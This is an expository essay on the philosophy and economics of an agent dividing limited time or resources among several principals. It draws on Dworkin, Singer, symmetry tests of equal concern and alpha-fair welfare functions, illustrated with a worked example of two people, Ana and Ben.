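# Equal concern and unequal allocation when one agent serves several principals

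## The distinction between equal concern and equal allocation

Many people act on behalf of several others at once. A trustee manages one fund for three beneficiaries, a parent raises two children, a teacher has a class of thirty and one free hour after school, and a software assistant may take requests from everybody in an office. Economists call the one who acts the agent, and the people or bodies it acts for its principals. A principal has interests, meaning that things can go better or worse for it, and usually also has the authority to tell the agent what to do. Some principals have interests but hardly any authority, as a small child does with her parents. Others may use their authority against their own interests, as when a client instructs his lawyer to do something that will leave him worse off. Division is difficult mainly because of the principals' interests.

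An agent seldom has enough time, money or attention to give her principals everything they could use, so she has to choose an allocation, meaning how much each principal receives. Equal shares are appealing because an agent who spends eight hours on one principal and two on another sounds as if she is making excuses when she says she cares about them equally.

*Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018), by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, examines six reasons for objecting to inequality. The one that best fits an agent with several principals is that an inequality can arise because someone who owes a good to several parties fails to give their interests equal concern. On this account, the fault is the lack of equal concern, and unequal amounts are at most a symptom of it. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports Scanlon's view that the reasons behind an outcome matter, not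 the outcome itself, so even a lottery could show equal concern. If he is right, when an agent gives one principal eight hours and another two, we can't tell whether she showed them equal concern until we know why she divided her time that way.

### Five things that can be equal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) points out that calling two things equal raises the question "in what respect?" Egalitarians have never agreed on the answer. The encyclopedia's *Egalitarianism* (2025) lists resources, opportunities and welfare among the goods that different egalitarians want to equalise. For an agent with several principals, there are five possible answers to distinguish. A teacher with one free hour and two pupils who need help with reading can illustrate them.

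- Concern is how much the teacher cares about each pupil's interests. It is an attitude, and nobody can read it off a timetable.
- Weights belong to a calculation. If the teacher decides by adding up the good that her time would do, she multiplies each pupil's benefit by some number before adding, and those numbers are the weights. They are equal if a given amount of progress counts the same whichever pupil makes it.
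- Chances are the pupils' probabilities of getting the help. If she tosses a coin for the whole hour, each pupil has a chance of one half.
- Shares are the amounts of the resource that the pupils actually receive, such as thirty minutes each.
- Results are how well the pupils end up, for instance how fluently each of them reads by the summer.

Chances, shares and results can each be equal while others are not. A coin toss for the hour gives two pupils equal chances, but one then gets sixty minutes and the other gets none. Thirty minutes each might teach one pupil to read but do nothing for the other, who needs glasses. Equal results might take fifty minutes for one and ten for the other, or might be impossible however the teacher divides the hour.

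Aristotle distinguished numerical equality, which gives everyone the same quantity, from proportional equality, which gives people goods in proportion to some relevant quality. If one person has that quality in amount X and another in amount Y, they should receive goods in amounts X′ and Y′ such that X/Y = X′/Y′. A teacher who takes need as the relevant quality, and who judges that one pupil needs twice as much help as another, would split an hour between them into forty minutes and twenty. The formula doesn't specify which quality is relevant, and both aristocrats and democrats have used it. But it does show that a person can defend unequal amounts in the name of equality without misusing the word.

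Most modern writers base this distinction on equality of moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can deny that people should live in the same condition or receive the same treatment and still be an egalitarian, if they hold that nobody counts for more than anybody else when we decide what to do. Deriving an allocation from that idea is difficult.

### Dworkin's two rights

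The best-known statement of the distinction came from a dispute over university admissions. In 1970 the University of Washington Law School rejected an applicant named DeFunis, whose grades and test scores would have won him a place if he had belonged to one of the minority groups the school favoured. He argued in court that the school had violated his right to equality. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed the case in a February 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books, later a chapter of his book *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He replied that two different rights are called the right to equality.

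A right to equal treatment is a right to an equal distribution of some opportunity, resource or burden. Dworkin's example is voting, where every citizen gets one vote even if a more complicated arrangement would do more for the general welfare. A right to treatment as an equal is a right to be treated "with the same respect and concern as anyone else", and it does not guarantee any particular amount. Dworkin imagines a parent with two children who have the same disease. It is killing one and making the other uncomfortable, and only one dose of the drug remains. Dworkin says that a parent who flips a coin for the dose does not show equal concern.

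Flipping a coin for the dose gives the children equal chances, but it ignores the difference between dying and being uncomfortable. If the drug works, then half the time the parent would let one child die to make the other more comfortable, and it is hard to see how anyone who cared about both could accept that gamble. A parent who gives the dose to the dying child allocates everything to one child and nothing to the other, but the uncomfortable child has no reason to think she loves him less.

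Dworkin concludes that the right to treatment as an equal is the more basic of these rights, and that people have a right to equal treatment only in cases where equal concern calls for it. His example shows that equal concern can require unequal shares, but not that every right to equal shares comes from equal concern. Someone could hold that a citizen's claim to one vote, or an heir's claim to the half of an estate that her mother promised her, has a separate source.

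Equal concern does not justify every unequal allocation. For Dworkin, treating people as equals means taking each person's possible loss seriously, but a larger gain to others may outweigh it. He describes a law school that picks a few middle-class students by lot and charges them double tuition to pay for scholarships for the poor. Although every student who could afford the fee ran the same risk, Dworkin thinks the school wrongs the ones it picks, because it could have raised the same money by spreading the cost over the whole group. In the drug case, by contrast, the unequal allocation saves a life, and half a dose each might well have saved nobody.

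The same essay contains an argument for distinguishing concern from weights. Utilitarians, who judge policies by the total welfare they produce, often cite Jeremy Bentham's rule that each person counts for one and nobody for more than one. Suppose that officials follow this rule by adding up citizens' preferences, weighted equally, to decide who gets a scarce medicine, and that many healthy citizens are racists who would rather give it to a white patient than to a black patient who needs it more. If there are enough of them, the white patient gets the medicine. The black patient has then lost because other people think less of him, even though the officials gave every preference equal weight.

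Dworkin's remedy is to count only personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods, and to ignore external preferences, which concern what other people should get. He admits that the two are often too entangled to separate. An agent with several principals can face the same problem on a small scale when one of them wants another to go without. Giving the principals' preferences equal weight expresses equal concern only if the agent counts just their personal preferences.

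Dworkin was writing about what public institutions owe to citizens, and Clayton and Stemplowska (2014), in *Dignified Morality*, observe that his later book *Justice for Hedgehogs* treats political morality quite differently from personal morality. So we cannot assume that his duty of equal concern binds every trustee and teacher. The distinction between equal concern and equal allocation applies more widely, since Dworkin illustrates it with a parent, and it holds wherever an agent owes people equal concern for whatever reason. Dworkin still cared about how resources are divided, and he later worked out a theory of equal shares, which a course page at Pomona College explains using an auction.

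### Singer's two rescues

Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, makes a similar distinction in the third edition of *Practical Ethics* (2011). Because human beings differ in strength, intelligence, kindness and nearly everything else one could measure, he treats equality as a principle about how to deliberate, not a description of people. Under this principle, which he calls the equal consideration of interests, we should give equal weight to the like interests of everyone our actions affect. As he puts it, "an interest is an interest, whoever's interest it may be". If an act would affect only X and Y, and X would lose more than Y would gain, it is better not to do it, even if we are fonder of Y.

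Singer gives equal weight only to "like" interests. An interest in escaping agony is stronger than an interest in escaping a twinge, so he gives it more weight, whoever has it.

He then imagines coming upon two earthquake victims, one in agony with a crushed leg and one in slight pain with a gashed thigh. He has two shots of morphine. Equal treatment would suggest giving each victim one shot, but the person with the crushed leg would still be in much more pain than the other, and a second shot would relieve her more than a first would relieve the person with the gash. He would therefore give her both, because the marginal benefit of the second shot, the extra good done by one more unit of the resource, is greater for her even though she has already had one.

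This unequal allocation makes the results more equal. One shot each would leave one victim in considerable pain and the other in none, while giving both shots to the victim with the crushed leg leaves both in slight pain. Singer connects this with declining marginal utility, the tendency of each further unit of a good to do less for someone who already has plenty. An extra 50 grams of rice a day greatly helps a person living on 200 grams but matters little to a person with a kilo. Derek Parfit (1997) also observes that extra resources usually bring greater benefits to people who are worse off, and he warns against confusing units of resource with units of benefit. Because of this tendency, an agent who cares only about doing the most good will often look like an egalitarian.

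In Singer's second case, equal concern no longer leads to a more equal outcome. One of victim A's legs is already gone, and a toe on her other foot is at risk. Victim B has an injury that threatens one leg. There are medical supplies for only one of them.

| Who gets the supplies | What A loses | What B loses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A leg and a toe | A leg |
| A | A leg | A leg |
| B | A leg and a toe | Nothing |

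Treating A would make the results exactly equal, but Singer would treat B, because a leg is worth much more than a toe, even a toe on someone's only foot. A, the more badly injured victim, then gets nothing, and the gap between the two grows. Singer accepts this, which is why he calls equal consideration a minimal principle of equality. He thinks a more thoroughgoing egalitarianism would be hard to justify in such cases.

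Many people who accept Singer's verdict about the morphine will hesitate over the toe. Giving both shots to the person in agony helps the worse-off victim and also does the most good. In the toe case these aims conflict, and Singer's answer follows only if we also assume that giving interests equal weight means choosing whatever furthers them most in total. Someone could reject that assumption, weigh A's and B's interests impartially, and still think that a benefit matters more when it goes to the person who is worse off.

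Dworkin's work contains the same tension. Carl Knight argues that one of the two aspects of Dworkin's principle of equal concern seems to support utility, which favors a larger total even when it is unequally distributed. Dworkin and Singer therefore agree that equal concern does not mean equal shares, but their cases do not settle what it requires when the option with the greatest total is not the most equal one.

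### Concern for a principal's own sake

Singer adds that, after the earthquake, a rescuer might relieve a doctor's pain first so that she can treat other victims. Singer insists that the doctor's pain gets no extra weight because of her profession. The extra reason to help her comes from the interests of the people she will treat. An agent has intrinsic concern for someone when she cares about that person's interests for that person's own sake, and instrumental concern when she cares about them for what serving them brings, such as a fee, a favour in return or help for somebody else. As a moral ideal, equal concern means having the same degree of intrinsic concern for each principal. The rescuer can meet that standard and still treat the doctor first. Equal allocation, meanwhile, doesn't require any intrinsic concern. A consultant might give two clients identical hours only because they pay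 identical fees, and be willing to drop either for a better offer.

### Ana and Ben

The later steps are easier to follow with divisible hours and exact benefits than with Singer's whole shots of morphine and rough comparisons of pain. Suppose an agent can divide up to 10 hours between two principals, Ana and Ben. Giving Ana x hours does her 2√x units of good, and giving Ben y hours does him √y units.

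Each formula is a benefit function, which gives the amount of good that a given amount of the resource does a given principal. The square roots make marginal benefit decline, so four hours do either of them only twice as much good as one hour. The 2 in Ana's formula means that any given number of hours does her twice the good it would do Ben, perhaps because the agent is skilled at the kind of work she needs. The 2 describes the effect of the hours and is not a weight, so it does not mean that Ana matters more.

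The case assumes that a unit of good for Ana is the same size as a unit for Ben, that the hours can be split as finely as the agent likes, that neither person starts out worse off, and that the agent has promised nothing to either.

With 5 hours each, Ana gets 2√5, or about 4.47 units of good, and Ben gets √5, or about 2.24, for a total of about 6.71. Their hours are equal, but Ana gets twice as much good as Ben. Ben might ask whether an agent who cared about him as much as about Ana would be content with this split, and Ana might ask the same, since her hours do more good than his.

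## What makes concern equal

To say how an agent with equal concern would divide her hours between Ana and Ben, we first need a test of whether her concern is equal. The most exact test comes from the economics of the family. *Parental Preferences and Provision for Progeny* (Behrman, Pollak and Taubman, 1982) models parents, who divide food, money and schooling among their children, as having preferences about how the children turn out. In this model, the parents' concern is equal if their preferences have a certain symmetry.

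### Symmetric curves

The test is easiest to see on a graph for two children. Each point shows a pair of results, with child 1's result, for instance her earnings as an adult, on the horizontal axis and child 2's on the vertical axis. An indifference curve joins all the pairs that the parents think equally good. It usually slopes downwards, because if one child does worse, the other must do better for the parents to think the pair equally good. The children do equally well at every point on the 45-degree line from the origin.

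Concern is equal if every curve is symmetric about that line. Parents who meet this condition think it just as good for child 1 to reach 9 and child 2 to reach 4 as the other way round.

In *Peeking into the black box of economic models of the household*, Behrman also draws indifference curves for parents whose concern is unequal because they value the same result more highly when child 1 has it. When the children are doing equally well, such parents might accept a loss of two units for child 2 in return for a gain of one unit for child 1. Parents with smooth, symmetric curves would trade one for one at that point, because reflecting the graph turns a rate of two for one into one for two and leaves only one for one unchanged.

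Equal concern requires more than trading at one for one when the children are level, however. A father might do that and still worry far more when his elder daughter falls behind than when the younger falls behind by the same amount. His indifference curves would then bend differently on the two sides of the line where the children are level, so his concern would be unequal.

We can also state the test in terms of actions: if the two principals exchange situations, the agent must exchange what it does for them. Suppose the 2 moves from Ana's formula to Ben's, so that an hour now does him the good it used to do her, and does her the good it used to do him. An agent who gave Ana seven hours and Ben three must now give Ben seven and Ana three. An agent who gives them five hours each in both cases also passes, as does one who gives all ten to whoever has the 2.

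Because the test compares two choices, a single allocation seldom shows whether the agent passes, except when the principals' situations are identical. Exchanging those situations changes nothing, so the agent should give each principal equal hours. If the good can't be divided, the agent has to be equally willing to give it to either.

The two versions of the test are equivalent. If an agent's indifference curves are symmetric, then reflecting her options also reflects her choice. To show the converse, we can give her only two options, one in which Ana does well and Ben badly, and the same outcome with Ana and Ben exchanged. Exchanging Ana and Ben leaves her with the same two options, so if she strictly preferred Ana's success, she would choose it both before and after the exchange and fail the test. To pass, she must be indifferent between the two options, so both points lie on the same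 curve.

### How far the curves bend

Symmetry doesn't determine how sharply the curves bend, which Behrman treats as a separate question. At one extreme, the curves are straight lines, and the parents behave like investors, putting their resources wherever the total return is highest, whichever child receives them. At the other extreme, the curves are L-shaped, and the parents care only about the worse-off child, devoting everything to her until she catches up. Economists call this shape Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off members of society.

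Between the extremes, parents whose curves bend more sharply have greater inequality aversion, meaning they would give up more total benefit to make the results more equal. Curves of all these shapes can be symmetric, so parents with any of them can pass the test.

One intermediate shape, called Cobb-Douglas, joins pairs of results that have the same product. Behrman describes parents with these curves as neutral, meaning that they neither reinforce nor compensate for differences in their children's natural endowments. If talent multiplies whatever schooling achieves, a child's talent multiplies the product of the two results by the same factor however the parents divide the schooling, so it gives them no reason to prefer one division to another. Two sisters of unequal talent therefore get the same schooling, and the more talented one ends up ahead.

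Parents with equal concern will usually see their children do unequally well. They choose the best pair of results they can reach given their resources and what each child starts with. If one child is healthier or more gifted, the range of possible results is lopsided, and the best point in it is generally off the 45-degree line of equal results. Behrman makes an exception only for parents with L-shaped indifference curves.

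Singer's toe case fits this scheme. Singer would save victim B's leg, and someone more averse to inequality might save victim A's toe. Both can pass the test, provided that each would have made the corresponding choice if A and B had swapped places. They disagree about curvature, which is how much a gap in results matters.

Some philosophers think equal concern demands more than symmetry. Thomas Nagel imagined having one healthy child and one with a painful disability, and choosing between a city, where the second child could get treatment, and a suburb, where the first would flourish. Although he stipulated that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the other would from the city, he thought moving to the city would be the egalitarian decision because the disabled child's needs were more urgent. Kelleher (2015), in *Health Inequalities and Relational Egalitarianism*,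 reports Parfit's objection that this is priority for the worse off, not equality. Kelleher answers that the equality lies in Nagel's concern, since he loves both children equally and therefore attends first to the one in greater need.

The symmetry test supports only part of Kelleher's answer. A parent who moves to the city passes the test if he would also move with the children's conditions swapped, so giving priority to the worse-off child is compatible with equal concern. But a parent who would choose the suburb in both cases also passes. Nagel needs a further premise about urgency to conclude that equal concern requires moving to the city.

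Dworkin denied that parents show equal concern if they spend their whole education budget on the children likely to earn the most. Parents with straight, symmetric indifference curves over earnings might do that, and they would pass the symmetry test. Knight, in *Justice for Foxes*, replies on behalf of utilitarians that happiness, unlike money, is typically not a means to an end. Parents who wanted to maximise earnings might spend everything on a future investment banker and nothing on future teachers, but utilitarians don't aim to maximise earnings.

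Knight's reply also shows that the significance of symmetry depends on what the axes measure. When Behrman and his collaborators later estimated the curves of American parents, the axes measured earnings. A parent can be even-handed about earnings and still neglect a child who would have been happy in a badly paid job, so symmetry shows equal concern for the children only if the axes measure how well their lives go.

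### Caring about nobody

An agent who cares about nobody also passes the test. All pairs of results are equally good to her, so she leaves all ten hours unused, and she does the same if Ana and Ben swap situations. An agent who wished harm on both of them equally would pass as well. Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, repeats the philosopher William Frankena's example of a ruler who boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself. The ruler acts unjustly without treating anyone unequally.

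Governments have sometimes made people equal by denying everyone a benefit. *Equality in Law and Philosophy* (O'Brian 2010) describes *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), in which the United States Supreme Court upheld a city's decision to close its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. Black and white residents both lost the pools, although the city plainly closed them out of racial prejudice.

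Equal concern requires a certain level of concern as well as equality. Kelleher describes it as a requirement on the giver, who must have some degree of concern for each person and the same degree for all of them. Knight's analysis of Dworkin helps explain why equality alone can't determine that level. Knight asks us to choose between two distributions for a population divided into halves.

| | First half | Second half |
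|---|---|---|
| Equal distribution | 2 units | 2 units |
| Unequal distribution | 1 unit | 5 units |

If we choose the unequal distribution, people in the first half can complain that they would have done better under the equal one, and ask how we have shown equal concern for them. If we choose the equal distribution, people in the second half can ask why their loss of three units counts for less than the others' gain of one. Knight thinks both complaints appeal to equal concern, which contains one element that favours equality and another that favours greater benefit. These elements can conflict.

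Knight tests whether someone could keep the first complaint and dismiss the second by changing the unequal distribution to 1.9999 units for one half and 10 for the other. Anyone who attends only to the worse off must still choose two units each, giving up a large benefit to one half to spare the other a loss they would barely notice. He adds that Dworkin himself appealed to the second element. Dworkin objected to spending on blind or disabled people for as long as more money would help them even slightly, because everyone else would then be miserable.

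An agent who valued only equality could be content to leave Ana and Ben with nothing. She would lack equal concern, part of which is favouring greater benefit, because she would withhold substantial benefits from both of them without helping anyone. An agent with equal concern must at least count it as an improvement when one principal gains and the other doesn't lose. This condition excludes idle and malicious agents.

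The curve still doesn't determine how much the agent cares about Ana and Ben. Someone who cares slightly about both may rank every pair of results in the same order as someone who cares a hundred times as much, in which case their curves are identical. The difference appears only when the principals' interests compete with something else, such as the agent's own evening. The agent who cares more then works an eleventh hour instead of stopping after ten as the other does.

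How much concern is enough depends on the relationship. Kelleher borrows an account from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, on which someone with a special responsibility to another person sees that person's needs and interests as reasons in themselves. These reasons settle what to do unless something outweighs them, and they would not exist without the relationship. A parent plausibly has more of them than a trustee does. The symmetry test can show that a trustee cares about her beneficiaries equally, but whether she cares about them enough depends on her duties.

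### What belongs to a situation

Suppose an agent favours men and gives Ben eight of the ten hours. When Ana protests, the agent answers that being a man is part of Ben's situation. If we exchange their situations on that definition, Ana becomes the man and gets the eight hours, so the agent passes the test. Any other favouritism also passes if the favoured trait counts as part of the situation.

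Bernard Williams described this difficulty in *The Idea of Equality*, first published in 1962 (Williams 2005). He argues that nobody wants to treat everyone alike in all circumstances, so the principle can only require treating people alike in similar circumstances. But circumstances have to include facts about what people are. The principle then requires only a general reason for each difference in treatment, and a person who treats black people worse just because they are black can meet that requirement.

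Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, concluded that the principle of treating likes alike has no content of its own. To use it, we first need a standard for deciding which people are alike, and that standard already determines how we should treat them. O'Brian illustrates the point with an examination board that gives a first-class degree to one student and a second-class degree to another whose work is just as good. The dispute can be carried on without the word "equal". Someone who objects that the students are alike means that whatever earned the first student her degree should have earned it for the other. If the board replies that the second student is black, the right answer is that race has nothing to do with the quality of her work.

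Joseph Raz made a similar charge against Dworkin's principle. In a 1978 article that Waldron discusses, he wrote that a right to equal concern and respect is just a right to concern and respect, and that "equal" adds only that nobody has a greater right to it than anyone else. Raz went further in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), arguing that many inequalities trouble us because of the hunger of the hungry and the suffering of the ill, and that the gap between them and other people matters because it shows where the need is greatest.

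O'Brian, following the legal scholar Christopher Peters, allows that equality is not empty in one kind of case. A parent lets a daughter have dessert, decides this was a mistake, and then has to answer the daughter's brother, who wants dessert too. If equality gives the parent a reason to repeat the mistake, it has content of its own, but Peters thinks the reason is a bad one. The brother's sense of unfairness might justify giving him dessert, but then the parent is acting to keep the peace.

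The best reply to the charge of emptiness is to restrict what may count as part of a principal's situation. Williams argues that we can't make a trait relevant simply by announcing a principle about it. He thinks that someone who treats people differently in matters of welfare merely because of their colour is asserting his will arbitrarily, like a Roman emperor who decides to execute everyone whose name has three Rs. Williams observes that people who discriminate seldom appeal to colour alone. They claim that the group they mistreat is stupid, insensitive or irresponsible, and by doing so they concede that colour by itself is no reason for the mistreatment.

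Waldron defines equal concern in terms of people's interests. He discusses Israel's distribution of gas masks during the Iraqi missile attacks of 1991, when the government issued masks to its citizens but not to residents of the occupied territories, saying there were too few for everyone. The only equal distribution would have been to give nobody a mask. He compares three rules for deciding who should get masks first.

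- Under the government's rule, citizens come before non-citizens. An official may have considered non-citizens, in the sense of running a finger down a list and deciding against each of them, but nothing in the case for the rule serves their interests.
- A rule that puts rescue workers first does serve the interests of people who go without masks, because it improves their chances of getting help after an attack.
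- A rule that puts the most vulnerable first can also appeal to everyone's interest in protection. If people with sealed rooms face a 10 per cent risk of harm and people without them face 50 per cent, masks for the second group bring their risk down to about the level of the first.

Waldron concludes that equal concern excludes the citizens-first rule but doesn't decide between the other two. This answers the charge of emptiness, because a principle can have content without settling every question. A defender of the government might reply that a state owes its citizens things it doesn't owe to others. That reply relies on citizens having a special claim to the masks, which the defender must establish separately because it doesn't follow from equal concern.

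This restriction makes the symmetry test harder to satisfy. A principal's situation now includes only facts about their interests, such as how well off they are and how much good the hours would do them. Other traits may affect the allocation only by affecting those interests. Ana's quickness to learn can count because it changes how much good an hour does her. The agent who favours men now fails the test, because she would reallocate the hours if Ana's and Ben's sexes were changed and everything that bears on how they would fare stayed the same.

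Part of the dispute is about words. Greenawalt (1983), in *How Empty Is the Idea of Equality*, accuses Westen of declining to count substantive principles of equality as principles of equality, and Waldron agrees that a determined writer could state such principles without using the word. For an agent with limited time, though, "equal" adds a requirement that Raz's shorter formula lacks. A mother may care deeply about both her sons while caring more about one. If we knew exactly how much concern each son was owed, we could state it without mentioning his brother. We rarely know that, so the less favored son has to base his complaint on a comparison with his brother.

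### Equal weights without concern

Suppose two agents each have ten hours to divide between Ana and Ben. One cares about both for their own sakes, counts a unit of good to either as equally important, and adds up the units. The other is a contractor who cares about neither but earns £10 for every unit of good her hours do, whoever receives it. Both agents give Ana and Ben equal weight, so they choose the same division of hours. If Ana and Ben swapped situations, both agents would swap the hours they give them. The contractor ignores Ana's and Ben's names and sexes because these don't affect her fee, and she will work into the evening if the fee is large enough.

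The contractor and the caring agent allocate their hours differently once the fee changes. If the rate for Ben falls to £5 a unit, a unit of good for him is worth half as much to the contractor as before, so she moves some of his hours to Ana. The caring agent has no reason to do so, because Ben's interests have not changed.

The contractor and the caring agent also act differently when the fee depends on an imperfect measurement, such as a questionnaire that Ana fills in. The contractor will spend an hour coaxing Ana into a higher score, even if the caring agent would use that hour to help her in a way the questionnaire doesn't cover. If a colleague offers to take over the work for Ana and would do it better, the caring agent can hand it over gladly, but the contractor has a reason to keep it because she would lose the income.

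In these cases the agent's reward is separate from the principal's benefit. If we added a third axis to the graph for the agent's income and held that income fixed, the contractor would be indifferent among all the possible results for Ana and Ben. She is like the idle agent except that she earns a fee, and her intrinsic concern for them is equal only because it is zero for both.

A weight is the rate at which an agent would give up Ben's good for Ana's under the conditions of the choice. It doesn't show why the agent would make that trade, so equal weights are better evidence of equal intrinsic concern if they stay equal when the agent's rewards change.

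The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives a reason to think that no weight could amount to concern by itself. In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), he treats caring about someone as an attitude towards that person that involves wanting things to go well for her sake. He defines a person's welfare as what anyone who cared about her ought to want for her for her own sake. The contractor wants Ana's benefit in the sense that she works to produce it, but she doesn't want it for Ana's sake.

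Williams's essay gives an example of what Ana might be missing. A man spends his life trying to build a machine that couldn't possibly work. From a technical point of view he is only a failed inventor, but from a human point of view it also matters that he wanted to succeed. An agent who looks only at Ana's score takes something like the technical view of her.

An agent who isn't motivated by rewards might still want the total of benefits to be high in the way that a collector wants more stamps. Her weights are equal and would stay equal if her income changed. Dworkin thought utilitarians were like this, and Knight quotes his complaint that theirs is "concern for a commodity, not for a person". The collector and an agent who cares about Ben might act differently if they could drop him and take on Carla, for whom each hour would do slightly more good. The collector would swap without hesitation,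 but the caring agent has a reason to stay with Ben that remains even if Carla's larger benefit outweighs it.

A utilitarian can reply that she would make the swap because she also cares about Carla, for Carla's own sake. Knight similarly argues that utilitarians can claim to show concern for each individual by valuing each one's happiness equally. If he is right, we can't tell from the swap alone whether the agent sees Ben and Carla as people to care about or only as places where benefits occur.

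Ana and Ben may not mind which kind of agent they have as long as the fee is the same for both and the questionnaire is accurate. They have more reason to want an agent who cares about them if the rates are likely to change or if nobody can check her work.

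## How equal weights lead to unequal shares

If the agent counts a unit of good for Ana as much as a unit for Ben and wants to maximize the total, she won't divide her ten hours equally. If she starts from five hours each and moves one hour from Ben to Ana, Ana's benefit rises from 4.47 units to 4.90 and Ben's falls from 2.24 to 2, so the total rises by 0.19.

The agent can keep raising the total by moving time from Ben to Ana as long as a little more time would do Ana more good than it would do Ben. But each move makes extra time less useful to Ana and more useful to Ben, so the total stops rising when their marginal benefits are equal. With x hours for Ana and y for Ben, the marginal benefit is 1/√x units per hour for her and 1/(2√y) for him. These are equal when √x = 2√y, or x = 4y, so Ana gets eight of the ten hours and Ben gets two. The total is then 7.07 units, compared with 6.71 if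 each gets five hours. If Ana got a ninth hour, she would gain 0.34 units and Ben would lose 0.41.

With equal weights, Ana gets 5.66 units of good and Ben gets 1.41, so she gets four times as much as he does. She would have gotten only twice as much if the hours had been split equally. The agent still passes the symmetry test, because she would give Ben the eight hours if the factor of 2 were in his formula instead of Ana's.

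In *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) discusses the same problem as the division of a cake. He notes that on one interpretation, taken from the economist John Harsanyi, equal treatment of people's interests amounts to equal marginal benefits. The principals would find this equality hard to check. As Sen points out, a marginal benefit is counterfactual, since it depends on what one more unit would have done. Ben can count his two hours, but to know whether the agent has equalised marginal benefits, he would have to know what a third hour would have done for him and what the eighth did for Ana.

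Sometimes no division makes the marginal benefits equal. Suppose every hour does Ana three units of good and Ben one, however many hours they have already had. Then each hour the agent moves from Ben to Ana adds two units to the total, so she should give Ana all ten, for 30 units instead of the 20 from equal shares. The general rule is to keep transferring time until no further transfer would benefit the gainer more than it harms the other person, and here Ben has no hours left before that point is reached. A tiny difference would have the same effect. If an hour did Ana 1.01 units of good and Ben 1, Ana would still get all ten hours and Ben none, for a total of 10.1 units instead of 10.05.

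### Symmetric rules that disagree

Adding up benefits is only one way to treat Ana and Ben symmetrically. Economists compare the alternatives as welfare functions, rules that combine all the principals' benefits into one score for ranking allocations. The plain sum has no inequality aversion, so the way a given total is divided doesn't affect the score.

An agent with some inequality aversion might multiply the benefits instead of adding them. Economists call the product the Nash welfare function, after the mathematician John Nash, who used a product of gains in his theory of bargaining. It has the Cobb-Douglas curves that Behrman called neutral, so the 2 in Ana's formula does not affect which division is best. The product of Ana's and Ben's benefits, 2√x × √y = 2√(xy), is greatest when each gets five hours. The agent compares percentage changes, and would not move an hour from Ben to Ana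 because that would raise Ana's benefit by 9.5 per cent but lower Ben's by 10.6 per cent.

Maximising the product gives equal hours only because Ana's and Ben's formulas have the same shape. If Ben instead got one unit of good from every hour, the agent would maximise the product by giving Ana three hours and twenty minutes and Ben the rest.

An agent with extreme inequality aversion considers only the smaller benefit and makes it as large as she can, a rule known as maximin. She gives Ben more time until his benefit equals Ana's, when 2√x = √y. Ana then gets two hours and Ben eight, and each receives 2.83 units of benefit.

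These agents all pass the symmetry test, and their allocations are all Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could make one principal better off without making another worse off. Agarwal and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards*, argue that a controller serving several users will reach a Pareto-optimal policy by maximising any score that goes up whenever one user's reward does. That doesn't help us choose a score for Ana and Ben, since every division that uses all ten hours is Pareto-optimal, even one that gives all ten to the same person.

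### One formula for the whole range

A single family of welfare functions, called alpha-fair, includes the sum and the product, with maximin as its limit. Engineers use it to share capacity among the users of a network, and Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, trace it to work by Mo and Walrand in 2000 on network congestion. The agent picks a number α, which is zero or more, and transforms each principal's benefit u before adding:

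- if α is not 1, she adds up u^(1−α)/(1−α);
- if α is 1, she adds up the logarithms of u.

With α = 0 this is the plain sum. With α = 1 it ranks allocations as the product does, because the sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product. As α grows without limit, the agent's choice approaches maximin.

The number α measures inequality aversion. A small gain to someone whose benefit is u adds to the score in proportion to u^(−α). If Ana's benefit is twice Ben's, an agent with α = 1 counts a small gain to Ben twice as much as the same gain to Ana, and an agent with α = 2 counts it four times as much.

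We can now solve the example for every α at once. Write a principal's benefit from h hours as c√h, where c is 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben. That principal then contributes c^(1−α) × h^((1−α)/2)/(1−α) to the score, and a little more time raises this at a rate of ½ × c^(1−α) × h^(−(1+α)/2). Setting the rates for Ana and Ben equal shows that their hours must be in proportion to

c^(2(1−α)/(1+α)).

The exponent is 2 for the sum, so Ana gets four hours for every one of Ben's. It is 0 for the product and approaches −2 as the agent's rule approaches maximin.

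| α | Ana's hours | Ben's hours | Ana's benefit | Ben's benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 8 | 2 | 5.66 | 1.41 | 7.07 |
| 1/3 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 5.16 | 1.83 | 6.99 |
| 1 (product) | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 2.24 | 6.71 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.65 | 2.58 | 6.23 |
| No limit (maximin) | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.66 |

Sheshinski and Weiss (1979), in *Inequality Within and Between Families*, explain why the order can reverse. They study parents who divide spending between an abler and a less able child. Spending on the abler child is more productive, which is a reason to spend more on her. But her ability also makes her better off, which gives parents who dislike inequality a reason to put less weight on further gains to her. In the alpha-fair family, these reasons balance at α = 1. An agent who allocates five hours each because of this balance therefore has no particular preference for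 equal hours.

Symmetry still excludes some divisions. Sheshinski and Weiss prove that parents with symmetric preferences who dislike inequality never leave the abler child worse off than the other. Suppose the agent gave Ana one hour and Ben nine, so that Ana had 2 units of good and Ben had 3. She could instead produce 3 for Ana and 2 for Ben in six and a quarter hours. If she thinks the two results equally good, she should switch and use the time saved to help both. Giving Ana more than eight hours is also a mistake, because it lowers the total and leaves Ben further behind. So an agent who passes the symmetry test, wants more good for both and does not prefer inequality must give Ana between two and eight hours.

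### When equal shares follow

If Ana and Ben had the same benefit function, with each hour doing less good than the one before, their marginal benefits would be equal only at five hours each. Every rule in the table would then give them equal shares, and they would benefit equally. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because a utilitarian who aims only at the total produces equality by accident. He adds that this is rare because people differ so much in how they benefit from the same things.

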